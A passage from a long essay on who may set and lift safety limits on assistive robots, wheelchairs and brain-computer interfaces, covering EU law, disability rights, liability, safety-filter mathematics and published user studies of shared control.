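The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned" to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to bring it to a safe stop. In a care home that person could be a nurse, and the woman would have these powers only if the care home assigned oversight to her. In a private home it is unclear who would assign it, because the Act doesn't treat people who use a system for personal purposes as deployers.

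The 60 °C rule may fall outside the AI Act. In *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, Elizalde Carranza explains that the Act covers neurotechnology through the AI that assists it, but excludes software that only follows rules written by humans. The Act would therefore cover a decoder that learned from the woman's brain signals, but perhaps not a separate instruction to stop at 60 °C. Elizalde Carranza concludes that the Act may make new "neurorights" unnecessary, whereas Jotterand, Pouliquen and colleagues, in *Recommendations to the European Commission on Brain-Computer Interfaces*, want the EU to adopt such rights and revise device law to account for BCIs. The Act does leave a gap on the narrower question of who may lift a limit.

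The oversight duty does not apply yet either. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendment that postponed it. The duty will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, if the product needs an outside assessment. Systems already on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities have a 2030 deadline. A brain-controlled arm sold to a private buyer in early 2028 might therefore never have to comply.

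The rules for medical AI may change again before that. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) describes a Commission proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) puts the European Parliament's vote in December 2026.

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities applies more closely to the woman's complaint. Article 3 makes respect for individual autonomy, "including the freedom to make one's own choices", one of the Convention's principles. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Measures that affect how they exercise that capacity must respect their "rights, will and preferences", be free of conflicts of interest, last as short a time as possible and undergo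 regular independent review.

The committee that monitors the convention goes further and wants states to stop making "best interests" decisions for disabled adults. It also rejects tests of mental capacity as a reason to take decisions away from them. Both positions conflict with the Mental Capacity Act. The committee is right that such tests can hide prejudice, but support alone may not help a delirious woman decide about boiling water before the arm reaches her face. The convention binds states, so she would usually have to rely on national law to challenge a private installer.

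UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, calls for protecting autonomy, freedom of thought and informed consent. It isn't binding, and it deals more with manipulation and the misuse of brain data than with limits on what a device will do.

### Responsibility after an override

Suppose the arm stops at 65 °C, and the woman lifts the block and burns her lip on the coffee. She knowingly took the risk, so she is responsible for the burn. If the arm jerked, the manufacturer is still responsible for the jerk, because she accepted the risk of hot coffee, not of a faulty motor. If she spills the coffee on a child, she may be responsible for that too, since she could accept the risk only for herself.

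When a user can't lift a block, more of the responsibility for its effects falls on whoever imposed it. A driver who crashes into a braking tanker because his car blocked a lane change couldn't have avoided the crash at that moment. He may still share the blame if he was following too closely.

Legal liability matches this only in part. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects in the updates they control. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for being unable to get a drink because a limit stopped their robotic arm. Manufacturers therefore have a much stronger legal reason to avoid blocking too little than to avoid blocking too much.

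A user who could have overridden the machine but didn't is easy to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", because a human with little control absorbs the blame for a system's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs an impact. Failing to override should count against a user only if they knew that something was wrong, had time to act and could operate the control. If a misread command sends a hot cup towards a visitor 20 cm away at 20 cm/s, it arrives in one second. A stop command that takes two seconds to decode would come too late, and the designer remains responsible. If the user watched the cup approach for ten seconds with a working stop command and did nothing, they share the responsibility. The same conditions should apply to a nurse who formally oversees twelve residents' devices but can see only one of them.

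### A procedure for contesting a limit

The woman can't contest a limit that she doesn't know about, so the procedure has to begin when someone sets it.

1. Whoever sets the limit gives her a written reason, including whom it protects and who can lift it.
2. The device tells her whenever the limit acts, and logs it.
3. She can appeal to someone who neither set the limit nor gains from it.
4. The limit has a review date, and lapses if nobody renews it with reasons.
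5. The manufacturer gives her notice before an update changes the limit.

The reason given for the 60 °C rule could be two sentences: "The arm stops 20 cm from your face if the gripper measures more than 60 °C. You asked for this after a spill, and the installer will remove it if you ask." Saying only "for your safety" would not be enough, because it would give her nothing to dispute.

Each log entry should record the command, the temperature reading, what the arm did and whether she overrode it. Phiri, in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, asks whether organisations can show what oversight looked like, not merely that it took place. A log like this would let a reviewer reconstruct what happened on a particular morning. It shouldn't contain raw brain recordings, and the woman should decide who else may read it. The reviewer also has to talk to her, since the log won't show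 tasks she has stopped attempting, such as making coffee.

An appeal may take weeks. During that time, the user should be able to override a limit that protects only her, unless an assessor has found that she can't make this decision. A limit that protects other people should stay in place. The person who wants to keep the limit should have to justify it. A driver could use the same procedure to contest a speed cap that enforces the wrong limit on his street, but voters and courts should decide complaints about compulsory caps in general.

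The reason for a limit should determine when it is reviewed. A limit set because the user has a fever needs a review within days, while one that compensates for an unreliable decoder could wait until the next recalibration.

Thirty days' notice of an update would give most users time to object. A manufacturer that finds a dangerous fault can't wait that long, so it should be able to install a fix at once, explain it the same day and accept appeals afterwards. It should also name someone who can change the limits if it goes out of business. Otherwise, the woman could be left with a working arm whose limits nobody can change.

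## Building a limit that changes the user's command as little as possible

The same limit can restrict a user more or less, depending on how engineers build it. Suppose a hot cup must stay 20 cm from the woman's face. An arm that never lifts hot cups would meet this limit, but so would an arm that follows every command until the cup reaches the boundary, and the second arm leaves her much more control. Engineers usually build the second kind with a safety filter.

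A filter's calculations are simpler for a wheelchair near a drop. At a conference in 2021, the chief technology officer of LUCI, the wheelchair add-on with the 20-second release, drove a chair at the edge of the stage. He kept pushing the joystick forward, but the chair stopped inches short. Fortune (2021) reported that an ordinary chair would have tipped him onto the floor and landed on top of him.

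### How a safety filter works

Engineers do the first two steps before anyone uses the device, and the filter repeats the other two many times a second:

1. Define the failure states, such as a wheel over the edge.
2. Compute the safe states, from which the device can still avoid failure.
3. Check whether the user's latest command would take the device out of the safe states.
4. Pass the command if it is safe, and change it if it is not.

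Step 2 is necessary because an accident can become unavoidable before anything has gone wrong. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the basic problem of safety-critical control. If a wheelchair can brake at 1 m/s² at most, it needs v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s, so it needs half a metre from 1 m/s. A chair moving at that speed 30 cm from the stairs hasn't fallen yet, but it can no longer stop in time.

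If d is the distance to the edge, the margin is

h = d − v²/2

Here, h is the distance that would be left if the chair braked as hard as possible from now on. At a distance of 2 m and a speed of 1 m/s, h is 1.5 m. The chair can still stop in time as long as h is not negative.

Few devices have such a simple formula. For the others, engineers can compute the margin with a rule that refers to itself:

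V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

Here x is the state of the device (for the chair, its distance and speed), u is a command, and f(x, u) is the state one step later. g(x) is the device's current distance from failure, and V(x) is the smallest that distance will get if the device does everything it can from now on to avoid failure. When g is the distance to the edge, V equals h.

### Braking at the last moment or slowing early

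A last-resort filter passes every command until the margin reaches zero, then ignores the user and takes the strongest action it can to prevent failure. The wheelchair would continue at 1 m/s until it was half a metre from the stairs, then brake fully and stop at the edge one second later. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the least restrictive design in principle, but adds that the device can jerk back and forth between the user's command and the filter's if someone keeps driving it toward the boundary.

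The alternative is to choose, at each step, the safe command closest to the user's. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, write this as a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u_human − u‖² subject to Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x)

The first part measures how far the filter's command u is from the user's command u_human. With several controls, the filter squares the change in each and adds the squares, so one large change counts for more than several small ones. The designer has to decide how to weigh a change in steering against a change in speed, since they have different units.

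The second part is the safety condition. Q(x, u) is the margin that would remain if the device carried out u for one step and then did everything it could to avoid failure. The number γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, is the share of the margin that must remain after each step. If γ were 1, the margin could never shrink, so the chair could never approach the stairs.

Suppose the woman turns a corner at 1 m/s, and the chair's sensors first detect the stairs from 2 m away. The filter acts every 0.1 seconds, and γ is 0.95, so the margin may fall by at most 5% per step. If she held her speed, the chair would travel 10 cm and the margin would fall from 1.5 m to 1.4 m, or 6.7%. The margin must stay at or above 1.425 m, so the filter slows the chair to about 0.976 m/s, a change she might not notice.

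If she keeps pushing forward, the filter repeats the calculation and brakes a little harder, up to about 0.34 m/s². The chair then moves slowly towards the edge without going over it. Under this rule, the margin never falls below zero. The filter always has at least one permitted command, because braking fully keeps the margin where it is.

The drawback of the gentler filter is that it takes over much sooner. With a clear view of the stairs, it would start to slow a chair moving at 1 m/s from 2.5 m away, whereas the last-resort filter would start at 0.5 m. Suppose the woman wants to stop 10 cm from the top step to call to someone below. Starting from 2 m away, she could do this in 2.4 seconds by braking at the right moment, and the last-resort filter would never intervene. The gentler filter would make her take about 5.3 seconds. Although it makes the smallest change its rule allows at each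 moment, it changes her commands more over the whole trip than safety requires.

Lowering γ makes the filter intervene later. At 0.8, slowing starts 1 m from the edge. At 0, the filter can let the user use up the whole margin in a single step, so it intervenes almost as late as the last-resort filter. The effect of γ also depends on how often the filter acts. Oh and colleagues used 0.7 with 30 steps a second, which lets the margin shrink by about two-thirds in a tenth of a second.

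### What drivers noticed

Oh and colleagues tested both designs on 83 people in a racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants drove a fast car around the Silverstone circuit with a slower car to overtake. They failed if they left the track or touched the other car. The closest-command filter was assigned to 29 participants, the last-resort filter to 29, and no filter to 25.

Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes with their group's filter or none, then five more minutes without help. Before the ten-minute session, the researchers told all participants only that they might get AI assistance, so that believing they had help would not favour one group. Arrows on the screen showed the direction and size of each correction. Both filters used the same estimate of danger, so any difference between them came from how they intervened.

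The closest-command filter intervened for 30.3% of the session and the last-resort filter for 19.7%, but the closest-command filter had the smaller mean change to the driver's command, at 0.184 compared with 0.305. These figures are distances between the driver's command and the one that reached the car, with steering, throttle and brake each on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper describes them as the size of the interventions, but its charts of the same measure include moments without any, so the means may too. If the means cover only the interventions, the two filters made almost the same total correction, since 30.3% of 0.184 is about 0.056 and 19.7% of 0.305 is about 0.060. If they cover the whole session, the closest-command filter made about 40% less correction overall.

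Drivers felt significantly more in control with the closest-command filter than with the last-resort filter, and they found the drive smoother. They were also more satisfied than drivers with the last-resort filter or no filter. The closest-command filter brought failures close to zero, significantly below the rate for unassisted drivers. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety, and neither significantly reduced collisions with the other car compared with unassisted driving.

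Unassisted drivers rated their control highest on average, but the difference between them and drivers with the closest-command filter was not statistically significant. Oh and colleagues conclude that the filter "does not compromise human agency". The result doesn't establish this, because a test can miss a real difference. If the filter lowered ratings by half a standard deviation, a moderate drop, a simple comparison of groups this size would miss it more than half the time. To show that the filter does not meaningfully reduce drivers' control, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, then show that the actual loss is smaller. *Minimal Intervention Shared Control with Guaranteed Safety under Non-Convex Constraints* (2025) hypothesizes that a similar controller does not decrease users' perception of being in control, which would require the same kind of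 evidence.

The lap times in the paper's appendix are a possible warning about over-reliance. The unassisted drivers' average times improved from session to session, presumably through practice. Both filter groups were fastest in the second session, when they had help, then slowed down without it in the third and ended slightly behind the unassisted group. None of these differences was significant either, so they justify a longer study but don't establish over-reliance.

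Some wheelchair users have the same worry. Kairy, Rushton and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring Powered Wheelchair Users and Their Caregivers’ Perspectives*, showed 12 users a video of a prototype that avoids obstacles by itself. A 22-year-old man with muscular dystrophy feared he would rely on it more than he needed to and that it could make him lazy. A man of the same age and diagnosis, probably the same person, expected it to react faster than he could if someone stepped out from a corner. A 25-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis trusted her own control of the chair more than a machine's reactions.

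Averages can hide this kind of disagreement. In *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026), people steered a robot arm with several types of assistance. One group preferred no assistance, and another preferred assistance with a safety filter. Users had mixed impressions of assistance without the filter, and they felt less in control when the assistance departed from what they intended.

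Who chooses γ also matters. Oh and colleagues settled on 0.7 after trying the filter themselves. They then tested ten values from 0 to 0.9 with an automated driver. Higher values made the ride smoother but changed the driver's commands more on average. The value 0.7 did best on a score that gave equal weight to the size of the changes, the smoothness of the inputs and the smoothness of the ride. Individual users might weigh these differently. Someone with a painful back might care most about a smooth ride, and someone else might hate every correction. In theory any permitted value of γ is equally safe, so a manufacturer could let each user choose one from a tested range.

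### What breaks the guarantee

The proof that a filter prevents failure applies to a model of the device, and real devices differ from their models. Suppose the wheelchair's sensor places the stairs 20 cm further away than they are. The last-resort filter would start braking 30 cm from the real edge, and the chair would go over at about 0.63 m/s. The gentler filter would also let the chair go over, but at about 0.1 m/s and only after the woman had pushed forward for four seconds, which would give her time to see the mistake and let go.

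Real sensors make such mistakes. LUCI's maker says in Mobility Management (2021) that the system may mistake mud, snow, water or sand for firm ground, and that sudden changes in light can cause problems. In the maker's own tests, also reported in Mobility Management, the chair always slowed before reaching a stationary object it had detected, but it stopped completely only about 95% of the time. Sensors can also miss objects entirely. The robotic wheelchair in *Design and validation of an intelligent wheelchair towards a clinically-functional outcome* touched objects in doorways because they were in a blind spot between its laser sensors.

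Engineers can add a buffer to allow for sensing errors. When Wang and colleagues tested one filter on a simulated race car, a small buffer raised the share of collision-free runs from 98% to 100% and hardly slowed the car. Indoors, a buffer can restrict the user much more. A wheelchair 65 cm wide has 7.5 cm to spare on each side of an 80 cm doorway, so a 20 cm buffer would keep its user out of the room.

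The brakes can also be weaker than the value used in the model. If a slope cuts the chair's braking from 1 m/s² to 0.5 m/s², the last-resort filter starts braking too late, and the chair reaches the stairs at about 0.71 m/s. The gentler filter in this example never needs more than 0.34 m/s², so it would still stop the chair. LUCI's maker warns in Mobility Management that slopes and high speeds can prevent a complete stop. It also left out emergency braking because a sudden stop could tip the chair or throw the person out. The "maximum braking" in the formula should therefore be the hardest braking the person can safely take, which may be well below what the motors can do.

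Timing matters too, because the filter acts only at intervals. *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* reports that the arm briefly violated its safety limits, partly because the controller updates the arm's position in separate steps.

Learned approximations introduce another kind of error. Wang and colleagues say that calculating the margin exactly becomes impractical above about six variables. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables if each joint contributes an angle and a speed. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a neural network for more than three weeks to estimate the margin from 133 measurements.

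The network wasn't accurate enough for the search the formula requires. When the filter searched all possible commands for the safe one closest to the driver's, it didn't keep the car safe enough. Oh and colleagues instead had the filter consider 2,000 commands on a straight line between the driver's command and that of a second network, trained to avoid failure. The filter picks the closest safe command on that line, but a closer one may exist elsewhere. If the driver is heading for the other car at full speed and the second network would brake hard, the filter considers various degrees of braking but not a slight swerve at full speed.

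Wang and colleagues measured such errors with a computer-driven car on a simulated track simple enough for an exact answer. One hand-designed filter mistook unsafe states for safe ones at a rate of 2.35%, yet the car crashed in 27 of 100 runs. They suspect that a shortcut in the calculation caused the crashes. A neural filter made no such mistakes and had no crashes, but it mistook safe states for unsafe ones at a rate of 36.8%. The car still got further with this filter than with any other, because it could race well without entering the states that the filter wrongly rejected.

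Wang and colleagues treat the second kind of mistake as caution, since it may slow the car but doesn't endanger it. With an assistive device, it can be a serious loss for the user. The wrongly rejected states might include the space beside the woman's bed, which she can't avoid by taking a different route, as a racing car could.

Tests can limit the first kind of mistake but not rule it out. On a more complex track, Wang and colleagues simulated a million starting points for two seconds each to establish, with near certainty, that no more than 1% of the states they certified were unsafe. That limit applies to starting points picked at random, but people don't move around their homes at random. If the spot where the woman parks at the kitchen table is one of the wrongly certified states, she will face the error at every meal.

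### Choosing the failure states

A filter forbids every failure state and allows every other state, so choosing the failure states means deciding which harms to prevent, and to whom. Oh and colleagues describe the conditions under which a robot must operate safely as a "social contract" between its operator, the public and policymakers. No calculation can establish whether a wheelchair user should be free to risk a scraped hand, though engineers can calculate how to keep the wheelchair off the stairs.

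The users Kairy and colleagues interviewed described falling off a kerb, into a ditch and off a slope in a theatre, as well as scraping their knuckles in doorways and damaging door frames. Nearly everyone would count a fall as a failure. If scraped knuckles counted too, the chair would have to stop at some doorways that people now get through, and many would probably prefer the scrape. One man objected even to the sensors, because they would make his chair too wide for places he uses.

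According to Mobility Management, LUCI deliberately ignores obstacles above the base of the chair so that users can pull up to a table or desk. Users can therefore bump into the tabletop, a risk the designers accepted. The system allows small drops, about 3 to 4 inches on most chairs, and tries to prevent larger ones. The limit is the wheelchair manufacturer's published figure, since most chairs can't measure their own centre of gravity (Mobility Management). The point at which a chair tips depends on the user's weight, posture and accessories, so a person with a heavy bag on the back of the chair may tip over on a step that the system permits.

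Designers also have to decide how badly they expect other people to behave. Oh and colleagues did not train their filter against a rival who might swerve into the driver on purpose, because no one could overtake such a rival safely. They accepted some risk of collision so that the drivers could race. If a wheelchair's filter were designed for the worst that every passer-by might do, the wheelchair would hardly move in a busy corridor, and its user might stop going out.

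For the woman with the robotic arm, the choice of failure states matters more than the choice of filter. If failure is defined as a cup hotter than 60 °C within 20 cm of her face, no filter can let her drink her coffee. If it is defined as spilling the coffee, the arm can bring her the cup as long as it moves slowly and keeps the cup level. Wang and colleagues mention filters that researchers have trained to stop a robot from spilling what it carries. Predicting a spill is harder than measuring a temperature, and this definition leaves it to her to avoid burning her tongue.

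The written reason she receives for a limit should therefore name the failure it is meant to prevent, such as a spill, as well as the zone the arm may not enter.

### Small corrections that defeat the user's goal

The size of a correction is a poor guide to how much it matters. Suppose the cup travels 80 cm from the table to the woman's mouth, and she commands 10 cm/s throughout. The 60 °C rule changes nothing for the first six seconds, then holds the cup still for two seconds until she gives up. Averaged over the eight seconds, it changes her command by 2.5 cm/s. A filter that slowed the arm by 2.5 cm/s the whole way would have the same average, but she would get her coffee less than three seconds late.

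Oh and colleagues' measure of agency has this weakness, but it suits their purpose because drivers who want to get round a track lose little by taking a slightly different line. For an assistive device, researchers should also record whether the user finished the task. LUCI's maker notes in Mobility Management that users sometimes want to get close enough to touch the dashboard of their van. A chair that always stopped a few centimetres short would score well because its corrections were small, even though the user could never reach the dashboard.

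A filter can also leave a device stuck. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, proved that closest-command filters can create stopping points at the edge of a forbidden area, far from the goal. Some of these points are stable, so a device nudged away from one drifts back. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, found that a device can also circle forever or move away without limit, though suitable settings can prevent both in many cases. They also showed that a device moving in two dimensions around a single bounded forbidden area always has at least one unwanted stopping point, although it may be easy to nudge the device away from it.

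Suppose the woman wants to move a hot cup from her left side to her right, and a round forbidden zone surrounds her head. The filter removes only the part of her command that points into the zone. If she aims slightly off centre, the cup slides around the edge and continues, but if she aims straight at the centre, the filter removes her whole command and the cup stops.

These proofs concern automatic controllers, which keep giving the same kind of command. A person can see that the cup is stuck and steer around the zone, if the interface allows it. *An Assistive Shared Control Architecture for a Robotic Arm*, by Gillini, Di Lillo and Arrichiello, describes an arm that a user steers with an EEG cap. The system was tested on one healthy user, the first author. The user has four commands for moving across the table, but only Forward and Backward along a straight line once the hand is close to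 an object. If a forbidden zone lay across that line, the user could push against it or retreat, but could not go around. A program that planned its own route around the zone would get the cup past it, but would have to change the user's commands far more than the filter does.

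## Setting limits on brain-computer interfaces

A joystick shows reliably when a user is pushing towards a forbidden zone, but a brain-computer interface doesn't, because its decoder can misread the user. If the woman's arm stops 20 cm from her face and the decoder keeps reporting "forward", she may still want the coffee closer, or she may be trying to send the cup back.

The arm's response to that signal depends partly on what its designer thinks people want. Suppose the decoder outputs "forward" 90% of the time when she means forward and 10% of the time when she means back. If she wants the cup at her mouth half the time, a "forward" reading is right 90% of the time. But if the designer assumes she wants a cup that hot near her face only 10% of the time, the same reading is as likely to be wrong as right. The arm would then treat a request for hot coffee as noise, largely because the designer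 expected few such requests.

A limit on the device can also prevent a user who can neither speak nor move from complaining about the limit. The device should at least show whether it stopped because the signal was unclear or because a limit applied. The user can try again after an unclear signal, but if a limit applied, trying again will only tire them, and they need someone to change the limit.

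### How a copilot infers the target

The UCLA copilot is one way to deal with unclear commands. Its engineers tested it on four people, three without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down, according to UCLA Samueli. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain the design in their preprint, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*.

The decoder moved the cursor left when the paralysed man tried to move his left leg, right when he tried to move his right leg, up when he tried to move both, and down when he kept still. Eight targets surrounded a central one. The copilot received the decoded movements and the cursor's position, but not the brain signals. At every time step, it gave each of the nine targets a probability, and each target pulled the cursor towards it with a strength proportional to that probability. Lee and colleagues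 had trained the copilot in simulation by rewarding movement towards the correct target and penalising movement away from it.

The paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute with the copilot, according to the published version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. The preprint gives 4.3 times for him and 2.3 times for the others. Most of the gain came at the end of each movement. The copilot did not significantly shorten the time people took to touch a target, but it cut the median time they took to then settle on it from 4.74 seconds to 0.05 seconds.

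The robotic arm used a simpler copilot. The user steered the arm across a table while a camera tracked four blocks and four crosses. The arm automatically picked up a block when it came close to one, and put the block down when it came close to a cross. Without the copilot, users had to hold the arm still above a block to make it grasp. The paralysed man moved the right block to the right cross in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three users together improved from 25 of 80 to 63 of 80. In a longer task, the paralysed man had to move all four blocks in a set order. He took about six and a half minutes and left 93% of the blocks in the right place.

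These results come from one patient, and he was a favourable case. The engineers tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each but couldn't decode their attempted leg movements well. They also excluded a session in which the patient had severe phantom pain and they couldn't train a good decoder. He could still use his arms, so he didn't need a robotic one. Eduardo Fernández, a biomedical engineer, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that the tasks did not simulate everyday activities.

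### Whose action it is

Fernández thinks the copilot helps without taking control away from the user. Lee and colleagues are more cautious. They expect future copilots to do more of the movement and concede that sharing control this way may reduce users' autonomy and frustrate them.

Choosing a goal is different from carrying it out. Each of the shorter trials had four blocks and four crosses, so 16 moves were possible. An arm that moved at random and always delivered a block to one of the crosses would make the right move about twice in 32 trials. The paralysed man did so ten times, so his brain signals must have influenced the choice, even though the copilot did all the grasping. When the right block reached the right cross, it seems fair to call that his action, just as someone who posts a letter has sent it even though other people carry it.

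The causes of his 22 failures are harder to identify. He may have steered badly, the decoder may have misread him, or the copilot may have grasped a block that he was only passing. Lee and colleagues write that the copilot inferred the goal correctly on every successful cursor trial. But a trial counted as successful only if the cursor reached the right target, so we can learn little from this about how often the copilot was wrong.

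Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, suggests a better test that keeps the decoded signals the same and varies the assistance. Engineers could replay a recorded session with and without the copilot. If the arm heads for the same block both times, the user chose it; if not, the copilot made part of the choice. The replay would be imperfect because a user who saw the arm going astray would have tried to correct it.

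A copilot's list of goals also restricts its user. If a task has no fixed goals, such as drawing freely, Lee and colleagues say that their system becomes an ordinary BCI. That doesn't help someone who can't complete the task with an ordinary BCI. The woman with the cup might want to push it away or wave the arm at a visitor. If neither action is on the list, the copilot won't help her and may pull the arm towards the cup. Users should therefore be able to add goals and switch the copilot off.

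### What a veto asks of the user

Even a good copilot will sometimes pick the wrong goal, so the user needs a way to stop it. Clausen, Fetz and colleagues proposed in *Help, hope, and hype* (2017) that every semi-autonomous device under brain control should have a veto, such as a deliberate eye movement that overrides the robot. They also argue that a user could be liable for failing to use the veto, as a driver may be for failing to brake.

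They also argue that a user can be at fault before anything goes wrong. Using a robot that one can't control well may be negligent if it could injure someone, as when picking up a baby rather than doing a less risky task. They compare this to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel. He can't control the car during the seizure, but he is responsible for the crash if he knowingly failed to take his medication properly. Similarly, a BCI user could be responsible for an injury she couldn't prevent at the time, if she could have foreseen it and was in control of her earlier decision to take the risk.

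This is a good argument for a limit on lifting babies, because the baby bears the risk. But it depends on users knowing how well their device is working. The paralysed man in the UCLA study noticed that decoding was worst when his pain was worst, so a user may be wrong to trust her arm just because it worked well the day before. The arm should show her how well it is reading her signals before she picks up anything that could hurt someone.

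Clausen and colleagues accept that the safe and legal uses of a device depend on how reliable its veto is. A spoken "stop" works well for people who can speak. For others, eye movements may be the best separate channel for a veto, but they often fail. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues, 2024) reports that many people with late-stage amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, cannot use eye trackers because they can't keep their heads steady, take a drug that widens their pupils, or have tired or failing eye muscles. People with complete locked-in syndrome can't move their eyes at all.

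The remaining option, a veto decoded from the brain, has to be available throughout a movement, so small error rates add up. Suppose a detector checks for a veto once a second and wrongly finds one in 1% of checks. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false stop during a 30-second reach is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. A stricter detector that wrongly finds a veto in only 0.1% of checks would reduce that chance to about 3%, but it would also miss more real vetoes. The user also has to produce the signal just as something is going wrong, while trying to control the arm.

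Another option is to have the arm move only while the user keeps sending a "go" signal. If the signal fades, the arm stops without the user having to produce a veto. The JACO arm works this way with a joystick, but holding a mental command is tiring. The arm also has to stop safely. If it is tilting a cup towards the woman's lips, it should level the cup before stopping, or it will spill coffee on her.

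### Checking the signal and the action

A device can also check a command before carrying it out. GUARDIAN, a monitor that Tasha Kim and Oiwi Parker Jones described in 2025, checks the evidence for a command, such as whether the decoder is confident enough in its reading of the brain signal. It also checks the action, including whether it makes sense in the current situation and obeys the safety rules. For example, an arm that isn't holding anything shouldn't carry out a command to pour.

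Kim and Parker Jones tested GUARDIAN on recorded EEG from nine people who had imagined four kinds of movement. They reported safety rates of 94% to 97%, although their decoders identified the right movement only 27% to 46% of the time and random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With decoders that weak, a robot couldn't do what its user wants 95% of the time. An arm that never moved would also be safe, so the safety rate is a poor measure of how useful the robot would be.

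A check on the evidence causes the most trouble for people with weak signals. According to *Embracing Trustworthy Brain-Agent Collaboration as Paradigm Extension for Intelligent Assistive Technologies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 15% to 30% of users never achieve reliable control, despite extensive training. A strict threshold could leave them with an arm that hardly moves. People with unusual wishes are worst affected by a check on plausibility. If the woman wants to pour her coffee over a plant, the monitor may class the command as an error. When an action merely looks odd, the arm should ask her to confirm it.

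Some engineers try to prove in advance that a decoder will cope with disturbances. One kind of certificate sets a bound on how much the decoder's output can change when its input changes slightly:

‖m(x + δ) − m(x)‖ ≤ Lε

Here x is the brain signal, and δ is a disturbance no larger than ε. The decoder gives each possible command a score, and m(x) is the set of scores. L is an upper limit on how much the decoder can magnify a disturbance.

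In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) tested whether such a certificate protects the user. With ε at 0.25, the certificate held for all nine people in the dataset. But under the most damaging disturbances Bindra found, the accuracy of a widely used neural decoder fell by 25.7%.

Both results can be true because the certificate limits how much the scores can change but doesn't guarantee that the decoder will choose the same command. Suppose a decoder scores "forward" at 2.0 and "back" at 1.8, and L is 50. The certificate guarantees that the scores will change by no more than 50 × 0.25 = 12.5. But if the score for "back" rises by 0.3, the arm goes the wrong way. To protect the user, a certificate would have to show that the change is too small to close the gap between the two highest scores.

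Someone would have to calculate these worst-case disturbances and feed them into the device, and noise from a loose electrode is unlikely to match them. Bindra also found the gap in two older types of decoder and concludes that it doesn't depend on the decoder's design. Three decoders are too few to establish that, although any certificate with such a loose bound would have the same weakness. A regulator who receives a certificate should therefore ask whether it covers the choice of command.

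Clausen and colleagues suggest that devices should continuously record what they do, so that courts can tell a malfunction from misuse. They admit that this invades users' privacy and arguably discriminates against them, because nobody keeps such records of people who use their own hands. Bindra found that a program could identify people from a decoder's internal data 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance, so a recorder should leave out that data as well as the raw brain signals.

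### Adjusting the pace of assistance

A check that can only pass or block a command is often cruder than necessary. Nagarajan proposes three modes of assistance. The device chooses among them based on the strength and uncertainty of the brain signal, the stakes, the user's state (such as fatigue), and goals set by the user or a clinician.

In fast mode, the device helps without asking first. In guarded mode, it might offer a ranked list of options or ask for a quick confirmation. In slow mode, it asks for explicit confirmation, declines to act, calls in a clinician or hands control back to the user. For the woman, the arm would use fast mode to move an empty cup. If it was unclear which of two cups she wanted, the arm would use guarded mode. If she seemed to want very hot coffee but the signal was weak, it would use slow mode. With a strong signal and a clear confirmation, she would get the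 hot coffee, which the 60 °C rule never allows.

Nagarajan worries most that assistance which adapts to its user may improve a short-term measure while making things worse for the user, which Nagarajan calls "neuroadaptive overfitting". Suppose the copilot learns from the drinks the woman accepts. When she is tired, she takes lukewarm tea because correcting the arm is too much effort, so the copilot brings her lukewarm tea more often. The arm is improving by the usual measures, because she makes fewer corrections and each drink arrives sooner, but she is drinking tea she doesn't want. She also gets coffee less and less often, even though no rule forbids it. To detect this, Nagarajan recommends measuring how often users override the device, how much control they feel they have, and how well they perform when the assistance is reduced.

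Nagarajan proposes the framework but reports no experiments with it. Confirmations would likely slow the user down. In the UCLA study's sessions without a copilot, the paralysed man needed a median of 10.1 seconds to select a target with the cursor. At that speed, confirming each of the eight steps in the long block task would add about 80 seconds to the task's six and a half minutes.

Chen and colleagues discuss a general version of this objection, that checking an AI system's output turns users into supervisors with little bandwidth for corrections. They answer that the system can ask for clarification only when the input is ambiguous. But someone with a weak signal produces ambiguous input most of the time, so they would get the most questions and have the most trouble answering them. Where nothing irreversible can happen, it would be better to let the device act and make mistakes easy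 to undo. The UCLA arm allowed this, because a user who had picked up the wrong block could put it back.

### Speech

A speech BCI turns a person's attempts to speak into text or a synthetic voice. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues distinguish executory control (over whether the device speaks and which message it conveys) from guidance control (over how the message unfolds). For setting limits, the most useful distinction is between whether the device speaks and what it says, because a firm rule about whether it speaks can protect the user, while one about what it says can silence them.

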